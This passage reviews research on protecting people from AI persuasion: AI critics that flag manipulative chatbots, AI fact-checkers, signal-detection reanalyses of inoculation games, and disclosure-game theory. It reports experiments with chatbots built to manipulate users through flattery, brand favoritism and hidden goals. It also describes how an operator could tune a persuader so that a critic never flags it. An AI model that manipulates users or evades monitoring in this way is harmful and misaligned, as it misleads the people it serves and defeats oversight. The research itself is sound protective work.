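*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested when a warning should appear and how much work it should require of the user. The critic is a cartoon dog beside the chat. It barks when a separate model detects one of five behaviors: flattery, favoring a brand, claiming to have had human experiences, slipping in a topic the user never raised, or encouraging something harmful. The dog names the suspected behavior and asks the user a question about the exchange, without giving a verdict.

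The researchers split 150 Americans into five groups of 30 and had them plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten points over 28 turns.

| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering | p-value compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 0.073 |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% | 0.073 |
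| Immediate warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 0.004 |
| Immediate warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.147 |

Only the dismissible warning had a statistically significant effect. In one decision, between two real hotels, the chatbot warmly recommended the one with worse ratings and a higher price. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible warnings.

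The team had expected the mandatory reply to work best because making people stop and think has reduced blind reliance on AI in some simpler tasks. They suggest that writing a reply may take up attention people need to examine the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention.

With 30 people per group, the experiment is too small to show that the other methods fail. Both briefings lowered compliance by about 12 points, and the gap between the two kinds of immediate warning could easily be chance (p = 0.194). Judging by the spread within each group, the true reduction from the successful method could be anywhere from about 8 to 28 points.

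People could flag any suspicious message with a click, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The dismissible warnings did not significantly increase flagging or the awareness of manipulation that people reported afterward. People in that group saw about 13 warnings on average, yet they rated manipulation as more absent than present.

People therefore seem able to resist a suggestion without consciously recognizing it as manipulative. A more mundane explanation for the low flagging rate is that people who see the dog barking at a message have little reason to flag it themselves, but this doesn't explain the awareness ratings.

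### Can a critic recognize manipulation?

Judged against the researchers' script, the model behind the dog raised about four false alarms per participant, roughly a third of its alerts. The script is an imperfect standard, because the chatbot sometimes manipulated people when it wasn't supposed to. But human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the messages meant to be neutral, so most of these apparent false alarms were probably mistakes.

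Smith and colleagues avoided the problem of detection by having the chatbot record, before each reply, any manipulative tactic it would use and the motive behind it. People in the warning group first saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. A small tag then appeared under each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and clicking it highlighted the phrase in question and showed the recorded tactic and motive. People with these warnings moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's hidden goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people without them.

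The team had first tried an independent model, but its labels rarely matched human judgment beyond chance. Two of the researchers labeled 100 replies by hand and measured agreement using kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other, and the model scored between 0.01 and 0.11 with them. The 78% reduction in the shift is therefore evidence of what warnings can do when the software already has the persuader's plan.

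Human coders agreed with each other much more in the *AI Watchdog* study (0.78 on whether a message was manipulative), perhaps because the tricks they were judging were more blatant. It is easy to catch a chatbot that claims to have childhood memories, but harder to catch subtle pressure. If trained researchers can't agree on what counts as manipulation, an AI critic has no clear standard to meet.

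None of the three teams tested a critic against a chatbot that argued a political case with dozens of mostly accurate facts, as the most persuasive models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did. They also didn't test a critic against a persuader trained to evade it. An operator could run its chatbot against a popular critic in advance and keep the wording that the critic didn't flag.

### When the critic is wrong

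A critic can also check facts rather than look for tactics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) ran two experiments in which 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, discussed each headline with an AI fact-checker, and then rated their trust again. The fact-checkers used GPT-5.1 with web search and began every answer with a verdict. The table shows the average change in trust on a five-point scale.

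| Headline | Checker's verdict was right | Checker's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True | Up 0.93 and 1.09 | Down 0.96 and 1.02 |
| False | Down 0.78 and 0.85 | Up 0.45 and 0.27 |

When a headline was true, a wrong verdict lowered trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it. People followed the verdict and apparently couldn't tell whether it was correct. They were somewhat more resistant to wrong verdicts that labeled a false headline true.

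The checkers still did much more good than harm, because they gave the right verdict between 80% and 91% of the time. The first experiment's figures imply that, with equal numbers of true and false headlines, a checker would have to be wrong more than half the time to make people worse at telling them apart. But the checkers may be less accurate against an AI persuader. The researchers took the false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and told the checkers to cite such sites where possible, and those sites won't have covered a statistic that a persuader has just invented.

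Early models made far more mistakes. In a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT 3.5 checked political headlines. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyzes the experiment, reports that the model identified 90% of the false headlines but was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% false. Anyone who relied on it would have doubted most of the true headlines.

*Feeling the Facts* (Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with a smartwatch. Its 34 participants watched short videos, and the watch buzzed and displayed a brief correction when a video made a false claim. The researchers set the buzzes in advance, without using AI, and included a few deliberate errors. With the watch, average belief in the false claims fell from 3.61 to 2.38 on a seven-point scale. When the watch wrongly buzzed at a true claim, people believed that claim less,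 although their belief in other true claims rose. When it failed to buzz at a false claim, their belief in that claim hardly changed.

The watch appeared to make people check more, as the average number of verification activities doubled from about 5 to 10. However, the researchers counted every glance at the watch as verification, so some of the extra activity was just reading the second adviser's answer. People spent no more time checking overall, and one participant admitted to waiting for the "lie detector" to buzz before moving on.

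A critic can shift people's reliance from one AI to another. Participants who were given Wachowiak and colleagues' critic rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, although it sometimes warned them about honest advice. Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A user who rejects an honest recommendation because of a false alarm may never learn that the alarm was false, and so have no reason to trust the critic less.

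Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot," an interface that makes people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings would have led people to leave. Participants who saw the warnings continued the conversation without pushing back in 40.5% of their messages. Those who did this more often moved further toward the chatbot's goal, though they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

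### Explanations, sources and questions

A critic's explanation may not help people judge whether the critic is right, because a language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers, some of which contained errors. They used the full source document, a tool that found relevant passages in it, or a second model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. With the passages, people were faster than with the full document and not noticeably less accurate. They were also faster with the explanations, but they trusted them too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long.

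This favors critics that show people the evidence over critics that argue. But a link is probably not enough. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that earlier studies found few people inspect the sources an AI cites, so a critic should display the relevant passage itself. Saying where the AI is uncertain may also reduce blind reliance.

This finding is in some tension with the simulations, in which critics that explained their concerns protected users better than a bare notice of risk did. The two findings are compatible if explanations make people follow a critic more closely whether or not it is right, since explanations would then help when the critic is accurate and hurt when it isn't.

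The critic can also ask the user questions. According to Gupta and colleagues, Danry and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged the logic of divisive statements better when an AI asked them questions than when it explained the flaws. Questions should also do less harm than verdicts when the critic is wrong. If a critic asks "What would you lose by choosing the other hotel?" when the chatbot's recommendation was sound, the user can answer the question and keep the recommendation.

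The cartoon dog asked such questions, and its dismissible warnings worked. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not compare the questions with verdicts, so they can't say whether questions worked better. People may have reacted to the bark and ignored the question, which would fit the weaker result in the group that had to write an answer.

A critic's question also helps only someone who can answer it. A critic that worked out the fees step by step would probably have helped the investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment more than a critic that asked whether they had compared the fees.

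### Who supplies and pays for the critic?

The company that runs a chatbot is best placed to give accurate warnings, because it can see the chatbot's instructions and record the chatbot's plans, as Smith and colleagues did. It also has the least reason to warn people if it profits from the manipulation. An independent critic has no such conflict of interest, but it has only the text of the conversation to work from.

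A critic can be independent of the chatbot and still be untrustworthy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe their own critic as a second layer of persuasion. It changed people's choices without making them more aware of being manipulated. A critic owned by a hotel chain could presumably use the same method to steer people to the chain's hotels. The researchers argue that someone independent should audit the critic as well as the chatbot.

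Political bias is another risk. In a study by He and colleagues, one fact-checker had left-leaning news sources and instructions, and the other had right-leaning ones. When participants could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning checker and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Yet a checker's political leaning made little difference to how much it influenced people, even those who disagreed with that leaning. Whoever configures a popular fact-checker could therefore mislead many people who don't share its politics.

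A critic also has to read every message. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of respondents considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. The critic's records could also reveal which users are easiest to steer, which would be valuable to the companies that people need protection from. The team therefore wants critics to run on the user's device, although its prototype ran on a server.

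Cost should not be a major obstacle. Wachowiak and colleagues spent about $700 in model fees on their main simulations, or roughly 4 cents per conversation. That includes the fees for the models that played the chatbot and the user. One of the two critics that struck the best balance between protection and false alarms was Gemma 3 4B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop.

Who pays for a critic could still affect how often it issues warnings. A company that sells protection by subscription has a reason to issue plenty of them, because software that never warns its users seems to be doing nothing. A critic paid for by the chatbot's operator might issue too few. Employers have a good reason to pay for a critic when an AI's bad advice would cost them money, as in the consulting study, but much less reason when their customers would bear the loss.

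An auditor could check for both kinds of bias by testing a critic with manipulative chatbots and with honest ones, as Wachowiak and colleagues did, and publishing the results for each. If the audit used only manipulative chatbots, a critic that warned people about every message could get a perfect score.

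## Do these defenses also make people reject sound information?

Many experiments on labels, warnings and lessons measure only how well people resist false or manipulative messages. *Signal detection theory* provides a way to distinguish people who have become better at judging messages from those who have just become harder to convince.

### Discrimination and doubt in numbers

Suppose a person accepts 70% of the true items she reads (her hit rate) and 40% of the false ones (her false alarm rate). The theory assumes that each item gives her an impression of how true it is. These impressions vary along a bell curve, and true items seem truer on average. She accepts an item if her impression of it is above some cutoff.

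Her discrimination, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average true item and the average false item, in standard deviations. Her response bias, or *criterion* (c), is the distance of her cutoff from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that she leans toward rejecting things. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the formulas:

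d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.524 and 40% becomes −0.253. Her d′ is therefore 0.524 + 0.253, or about 0.78. The table compares two defenses that would each make her reject more false items.

| | True items accepted | False items accepted | d′ | c | Correct per 100 if 50 are true | Correct per 100 if 90 are true |
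|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 | 65 | 69 |
| First defense | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 65 | 61 |
| Second defense | 70% | 25% | 1.20 | 0.08 | 72.5 | 70.5 |

The first defense only adds doubt. It does no harm if half of what she reads is false, but if 90% is true, she makes eight more mistakes per 100 items than without it. The second defense makes her better at telling true items from false ones. It also raises c, even though she accepts as many true items as before, so a rise in c does not prove that a defense did harm. We also need to know whether she accepts fewer true items.

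Most people are doubtful of news to begin with. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true (by 0.32 standard deviations).

When people rate items on a scale, researchers can treat each point as a possible cutoff and calculate the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The d′ values of 0.78 and 1.20 correspond to AUCs of about 0.71 and 0.80.

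A simpler measure, the gap between the average ratings of true and false items, can be misleading. Someone who accepts 90% of true items and 69% of false ones has almost the same d′ as the person in the example, but her gap is 21 percentage points instead of 30. If she became more doubtful and accepted 70% of true items and 40% of false ones, her gap would grow to 30 points, and she would seem better at telling true from false even though her d′ had barely changed.

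### The dispute over inoculation games

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied this method to five published papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID misinformation. Those papers had mostly concluded that the games helped people spot misinformation.

In the reanalysis, players' ability to tell true news from false improved by 0.17 standard deviations after the game, compared with 0.09 for people who had played Tetris or nothing. That difference was not significant (p = 0.61). Players' tendency to call news false rose by 0.57 standard deviations, significantly more than the 0.16 in the control groups (p = 0.012). So the games, like the first defense in the table, seemed to make people more doubtful.

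In one small experiment, 58 players lowered their ratings of real news from 5.71 to 5.30 on a seven-point scale, according to supplementary tables by Maertens (2020), and their AUC stayed at 0.88. The inoculation researchers consider this measure unreliable because it covers so few real headlines, and they suspect the drop came from the way these particular headlines interacted with the before-and-after design.

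The reanalysis gives stronger evidence that the games make people more doubtful than that they fail to teach people to tell sound information from unsound. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations around the 0.08 difference, so the true gain could be as large as the 0.20 that Lu and colleagues found for inoculation in general.

The inoculation researchers replied with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more inclined to reject everything.

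The critics analyzed five papers on two games, while Simchon and colleagues analyzed a much larger set of 33 experiments that also covered videos. But all 33 came from the inoculation researchers' own group, as Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation*, a commentary on the dispute. He praises Simchon and colleagues' analysis for its open data and preregistration, and says it made him more inclined to believe that inoculation works. But he worries that the experiments may share a flaw, such as test items with unrealistically clear signs of being false, which would make them much weaker evidence than 33 experiments would otherwise be.

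The choice of test headlines can also make added doubt look like better discrimination. In the largest study that the critics reanalyzed, 13,564 players improved from an AUC of 0.88 to 0.91 at telling true headlines from false ones. But the researchers had invented the false headlines, whereas the true ones had been widely reported. A player who becomes more doubtful will still believe headlines she already knows to be true, so she will rate only the unfamiliar false ones lower and will appear better at telling the two apart.

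"Unreliable" also doesn't necessarily mean false. In Roozenbeek and colleagues' experiments with cartoons on manipulation techniques, people compared manipulative posts with neutral ones, all of them invented. If the video experiments in the larger analysis used similar posts, both sides could be right, because people may have become better at noticing manipulative language but no better at telling what is true. Pennycook and colleagues found this pattern for the cartoon on emotional language.

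The critics later tested *Bad News* themselves in *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025). They followed up an Indian study of 1,002 people that had found an unusually large gain in discrimination (0.45 standard deviations). In that study, one set of headlines always came before the game and another always came after it, so the gain may have appeared only because the second set was easier. The critics gave the headlines to 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the two sets for half of them. Neither discrimination nor response bias changed significantly.

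This result doesn't fully support the critics' explanation. People who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve either, so the order alone can't explain the earlier gain. The new study was also small, used only two true headlines in each set, and had no control group. The critics also have a stake in the question, since they are developing a rival method in which people learn from many examples instead of explicit rules.

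Seabrooke and colleagues' criticism of the game's content is more persuasive. *Bad News* teaches people to recognize misinformation but gives them little practice at recognizing true news, and reputable newspapers also use some of the "manipulation techniques" it covers, such as polarizing language. They cite experiments by Leder and colleagues in which adding feedback exercises to the game slightly improved players' ability to tell true news from false.

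### Pooled data from outside the dispute

A third analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pooled individual answers from 30,530 participants in 30 experiments on several kinds of defense. The table gives some results from its main analysis of 19,260 people, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Defense | People who received it | Change in d′ | Change in c |
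|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.002 (−0.127 to 0.144) | 0.104 (0.008 to 0.212) |
| Media literacy lessons | 5,015 | 0.078 (−0.002 to 0.161) | 0.106 (0.049 to 0.157) |
| Accuracy prompts | 1,150 | 0.044 (−0.101 to 0.203) | 0.002 (−0.091 to 0.086) |
| Financial incentives | 1,246 | 0.199 (0.089 to 0.314) | −0.017 (−0.091 to 0.053) |

These figures support the critics of inoculation, but the added doubt is modest. If c rose by 0.104, the person in the earlier example would accept about 66% of true items instead of 70%, and about 36% of false ones instead of 40%.

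*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* included few inoculated people, and its method may have distorted the result. It converted ratings into "true" or "false", treated the midpoint of a scale as a missing answer, and dropped participants with missing answers. In all, it lost 28% of participants. Experiments with the game *Bad News* usually use a seven-point scale, which has a midpoint. If the game made some people less sure of their judgments, they may have chosen the midpoint, and the analysis would then have dropped them.

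In the pooled data, only financial incentives clearly improved people's ability to tell true news from false, and they did so without adding doubt. Paying people to read the news carefully is impractical, but this result suggests that they can judge news better than they usually do. Inattention may therefore be part of the problem, though the accuracy prompts, which were meant to correct it, had no clear effect.

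Spampatti and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Their advice to consider accuracy had helped people sort climate statements into true and false. In a follow-up analysis, the improvement came from judging false statements that argued against climate action. The advice did not make people noticeably more likely to reject true statements, including those that argued for delay. The gain was small, at 0.11 standard deviations.

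Pfänder and Altay are working on another pooled analysis, and in June 2025 they considered it unclear whether such defenses make people better at judging information or only more skeptical. The 13 experiments they had collected by then tested fact-check labels, media literacy lessons and similar measures, but not inoculation games. To settle the dispute over the games, researchers would need a large set of comparable true and false items that neither side chose, and a control group that sees the same material without the training.

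### A playbook of persuasion strategies

In an experiment reported in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (October 2026), Guo, Ye and colleagues tried to teach people about manipulation without making them doubt everything. They started with 214,646 claims examined by fact-checkers in 51 languages. They used GPT-4o to label the persuasion tactics in each claim, then sorted the tactics into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories, fabricated information and appeals to fear tended to occur together.

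The researchers assigned American adults to five groups and analyzed the 749 who finished:

- One group received no briefing.
- One received an accuracy prompt.
- One received only a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not make a claim false.
- One learned about the strategies, how common they are and which occur together, and practiced spotting them.
- One received both the lesson and the reminder (the full briefing).

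Each person then rated how believable 20 claims were on a seven-point scale. Seven were true, and GPT-4o had invented the other 13.

The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.80, which was just significant (p = 0.047). However, this was a secondary measure, and the researchers did not correct it for multiple comparisons.

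Average belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, between 5.08 and 5.09. For each briefing, the data ruled out a fall in this belief of 0.3 standard deviations or more. This is better evidence against a general rise in doubt than most inoculation studies provide. Belief in false claims fell by 0.23 points under the full briefing, but this effect was small and uncertain. The pattern resembles that of the second defense in the table.

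The benefit came mostly from claims on unfamiliar subjects, where the full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with an estimated 0.04 on familiar subjects. The researchers had planned this comparison, and the result makes sense because someone who doesn't know the facts has little to judge a claim by except how it is written. However, people rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing may have influenced those ratings.

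Uneven dropout is another weakness. In the groups that learned the strategies, 85% of people finished, compared with 92% in the others, so the people who stayed may have been more motivated. When explaining their ratings of false claims, people with the full briefing named a taught strategy only 4.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for people without a briefing.

### Language models learned much more from the playbook

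Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, and asked it to rate the claims while playing 50 different American adults. The full briefing widened the gap between its ratings of true and false claims from 0.77 to 2.06 points, an increase of 1.29 points, which is more than five times the estimate for people. The model also rated true claims as more believable after the briefing, whereas people did not.

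The reminder mattered for a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it learned the strategies without the reminder, it rated true claims lower (4.82 instead of 5.26) but not false ones, so it became worse at telling true claims from false ones. With the reminder, it became considerably better at this. The researchers did not detect a comparable benefit from the reminder in people.

The playbook also helped attackers. When GPT-4o used it to write false claims, the simulated readers rated them more believable (2.94 instead of 2.68 points). Giving those readers the full briefing more than reversed that increase. Only simulated readers saw these claims. The test also included no true claims, so it can't show whether the briefing made the simulated readers reject those too.

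*Beyond Belief* (2026) found much less benefit from teaching language models with examples. On a small Llama model, warning examples written by an AI made the model reject more of everything (c rose by about 0.3) and left its AUC almost unchanged. A message on an unrelated subject had the same effect. On one of Google's Gemma models, such examples lowered the AUC by 0.072, while a plain warning raised it by 0.061. An AI critic that works from examples of manipulation might therefore reject more without becoming more accurate.

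### A warning that protected mistaken beliefs

These experiments asked people to judge short claims. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how a warning affects a conversation with an AI that is trying to correct an error. The 2,144 participants were Americans who held at least one of six beliefs about economics that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that a government budget works like a household's. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, then tried to change each person's mind in three rounds of conversation.

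Before the conversation, some people saw a blank screen. Others read that AI models can be biased and that developers try to correct this, with no mention of either party. The rest read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favored the party they opposed. Those given the stronger version of this warning also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

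| What people saw first | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 | |
| Warning about the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Stronger warning, with photograph | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

Without a warning, 34.4% of people abandoned their belief completely after the conversation, compared with 22.1% of those given the stronger warning. That is roughly one fewer person for every eight warned.

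The researchers gave Democrats and Republicans opposite warnings, which can't both have been accurate, but both groups became more likely to see ChatGPT as biased against them. The warnings also made ChatGPT less persuasive, and this effect did not differ significantly between the parties. A politician could therefore make supporters less likely to accept an AI's corrections by calling it biased, whether or not it is.

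The warned participants kept paying attention. They wrote and argued more than the others, much like the people who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure of a campaign chatbot's instructions. Arguing back seemed a healthy response to a one-sided persuader in that experiment, but here it helped people resist a chatbot that was mostly correct, if the economists are right. So more arguing after a warning isn't enough to show that the warning succeeded.

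DiGiuseppe and Robison can't show how the warning affected discrimination, because their chatbot never argued for a falsehood. The warning might have reduced misleading persuasion by more than 28%. If the person in the first example became 28% less likely to accept true items, her hit rate would fall from 70% to about 50%. To keep her d′ at 0.78, her acceptance of false items would have to fall by 45%, from 40% to about 22%. If it fell by only 28%, she would be a worse judge than before, with a d′ of 0.57.

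### Does a loss of trust mean a loss of judgment?

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their stronger warning slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots, by 0.10 standard deviations. Support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy fell more (0.24). Orchinik and Rand used a more general warning and found no significant loss of trust in generative AI. The wording may explain the difference, since DiGiuseppe and Robison warned that a particular chatbot favored the other side, while Orchinik and Rand described what language models can do.

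Trust in AI is a poor measure of whether people can tell sound information from unsound. It is sensible to lose trust in a chatbot that misleads people, and someone who trusts AI less in general can still recognize when it makes a good argument. Guo and colleagues asked people directly about true claims, which is more informative. The equivalent for persuasion in conversation is to test the same defense against both accurate and misleading chatbots, which few researchers have done.

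| Experiment | Defense | What the AI argued for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues | AI critic | Good and bad choices, tested separately | Much less manipulation, but 8.6 points fewer correct decisions with honest advice |
| Greubel and colleagues | Disclosure of a bank's interest | Better and worse funds, tested separately | Little change for either |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Warning of political bias | Accurate corrections only | 28% less persuasion |
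| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr; Orchinik and Rand | Warnings of intent or one-sidedness | Political positions, with no comparison of accurate and misleading arguments | About half the persuasion |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Warnings about flattery | Approval of whatever the user did | No clear change in influence |
| Smith and colleagues; Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Warnings during the conversation | Hidden goals only | Less manipulation |

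The Chinese experiment with AI labels used accurate and false posts rather than conversations, and the label made people worse at telling the two apart. No one has tested the warnings that halved political persuasion this way. They may have led people to reject mostly weak arguments, or as much sound information as the economics warning did.

In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, investors followed the chatbot's good recommendations 87.2% of the time and its bad ones 65.6% of the time. If following a recommendation counts as accepting it, d′ was 0.73. It was 0.90 when the bank's interest was disclosed, and 0.82 for a human adviser with the same disclosed interest. These differences are small and may be due to chance. Investors were clearly more doubtful of the human (c = −0.44) than of the chatbot with the disclosed interest (c = −0.83), but no better at telling good recommendations from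 bad ones.

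## What should a receiver infer from what a persuader leaves out?

An AI may select information to favor one side, as Orchinik and Rand warned their participants, and this can mislead people even if every fact is true. How much a reasonable person should discount such information depends mainly on how many facts the persuader could choose from and how many it had room to show, which she usually can't see.

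### Five facts out of twenty

Suppose a chatbot argues that a new bus lane will shorten journeys, and the listener starts out thinking that this is as likely to be true as false. Each relevant fact favors the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the others. The chatbot gives her five facts, all of them genuine and all favorable. At face value, each fact multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5:

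odds = 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, so the probability is 7.6/8.6 ≈ 0.88

That is correct if the chatbot looked at five facts and reported them all. But suppose it searched 20 facts and shows five favorable ones whenever it finds that many. It will find them 99.97% of the time if the claim is true and 94.9% of the time if it is false, so:

P(true | five favorable facts shown) = 0.9997 / (0.9997 + 0.949) ≈ 0.51

| Facts searched | Chance of finding five favorable ones if the claim is true | Same chance if the claim is false | Correct posterior |
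|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 1.0% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 83.4% | 36.7% | 0.69 |
| 15 | 99.1% | 78.3% | 0.56 |
| 20 | 99.97% | 94.9% | 0.51 |

A listener who knows all this won't be fooled, but she won't learn much either. If the chatbot had only five facts and had to show them all, she could judge the claim correctly 68% of the time. When it picks five from 20, that falls to about 53%, barely better than chance.

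*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) found a similar loss in a model where the persuader has many true anecdotes but can send only one. The persuader tends to pick an extreme anecdote, even though it almost certainly has another that would nearly reveal the truth. A rational receiver corrects for the slant, but extreme anecdotes are a less precise guide to the truth. She sometimes does better listening to a poorly informed person who shares her preferences than to an expert with different ones.

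### Assuming the worst about silence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a receiver can sometimes force a persuader to reveal everything. Suppose restaurants have hygiene scores from 1 to 10, all equally common, and each restaurant can post its certificate or withhold it. If nobody posts one, customers expect the average score, 5.5, so every restaurant with a 6 or better gains by posting. Customers then realize that the restaurants without a posted certificate average only 3, so those with a 4 or 5 post theirs too. The average among the rest falls to 2, so the 3s post, and then the 2s. Customers then correctly take a missing certificate to mean a score of 1.

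The lecture slides *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (2023) give a short proof of a general version of this result. The receiver assumes the worst that is consistent with the evidence she sees. The persuader's best reply is to prove the truth, because anything vaguer would let her assume something worse.

In the bus lane example, suppose the listener knows that the chatbot has 20 facts and room to show them all. If it shows only five, she should assume that the other 15 are unfavorable. Her odds are then 1.5 to the power of 5 − 15, a probability of about 0.02. The same five facts can therefore justify a belief of 0.88, 0.51 or 0.02, depending on what the chatbot could have shown instead.

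Full disclosure depends on several conditions:

- The receiver can verify the evidence, and the persuader can't fabricate it.
- She knows that the persuader has the evidence.
- Showing it costs nothing, and there is room for all of it.
- She knows which way the persuader wants to move her.
- She assumes the worst about silence, and the persuader expects her to.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) gives an example in which receivers can't tell whether something has been left out. A hedge fund trades privately before it opens to outside investors. Investors don't know when the trading began, so the manager can cut off the early months and present the rest as the full record. However long a record he shows, investors can't rule out earlier losses, and even a manager who had none can't prove it.

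### What makes a rational receiver more skeptical?

Suppose inspectors have visited only half of the restaurants, chosen at random. A restaurant that shows no certificate may now have none to post. Restaurants that scored from 1 to 4 can withhold their certificates and pass as uninspected, so customers who see no certificate should expect a score of about 4.6. If inspectors have visited 90% of restaurants, only those that scored 1 or 2 withhold their certificates, and the expected score falls to about 2.9.

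Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, extends this idea to evidence of any complexity. He compares two receivers who differ only in what evidence they expect the persuader to have. Suppose a persuader with evidence A could pass for one with evidence B by holding something back, as an inspected restaurant can pass for an uninspected one. The first receiver expects more evidence than the second if, for every such pair:

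P₁(A) / P₁(B) ≥ P₂(A) / P₂(B)

In the restaurant example, there is one restaurant with any given score for every ten uninspected ones when inspectors have visited half of all restaurants, and there are nine for every ten when they have visited 90%.

Rappoport defines one receiver as more skeptical than another if she never responds more favorably to any message, whatever her preferences. He proves that a receiver who expects more evidence is always more skeptical, and that the reverse holds if both receivers consider the same kinds of evidence possible. The proof assumes that the persuader and receiver settle on the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. Expecting more facts on average isn't enough, because whenever one possible body of evidence would let the persuader present everything another would, she must consider the larger one at least as likely, relative to the smaller, as the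 other receiver does.

The theory may explain the "CSI effect." Rappoport cites a study by Shelton, Kim and Barak in which jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. A case without DNA results looks weaker to a juror who expects a modern prosecutor to have them.

This skepticism differs from the general doubt described in the previous section as response bias. A customer who thinks inspectors have visited nearly every restaurant still believes a posted score of 7, and becomes more suspicious only of restaurants that post no certificate.

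An authorship label could help readers decide how much weight to give a one-sided set of facts. A language model can draw on far more facts than most human writers, so five favorable facts from a model should count for less than five from a person, even if all of them are accurate. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, messages were about equally persuasive with and without an AI label, so participants showed no clear sign of reasoning this way.

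### Do people discount omissions enough?

Laboratory experiments suggest that people know persuaders hide things but don't allow for it enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose information to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough when the sender disclosed nothing.

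That experiment was about hiding evidence. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, compared hiding with cherry-picking. They recruited 414 students at Columbia and New York University and gave each a fixed role as sender or receiver for 30 rounds. In each round, a computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew balls from it. Each ball carried a letter:

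| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender saw the urn's color and all the balls drawn, and could show some of the balls to the receiver. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when that number was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Both knew how many balls the computer had drawn and how many the sender could show.

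Senders who could show every ball showed only about two-thirds of them. Senders with 10 or 50 balls to choose from nearly always showed as many as they could, and mostly picked the best ones.

Receivers partly accounted for the sender's selection. If only one ball was drawn and it was an A, the red urn was 82% likely, and receivers gave that answer on average. If the sender picked the best of 50 balls, an A was almost no evidence for the red urn, because 99.5% of 50-ball draws from the yellow urn also contain one. Receivers lowered their answer to 64%, but the correct answer for a fully strategic sender was about 50%.

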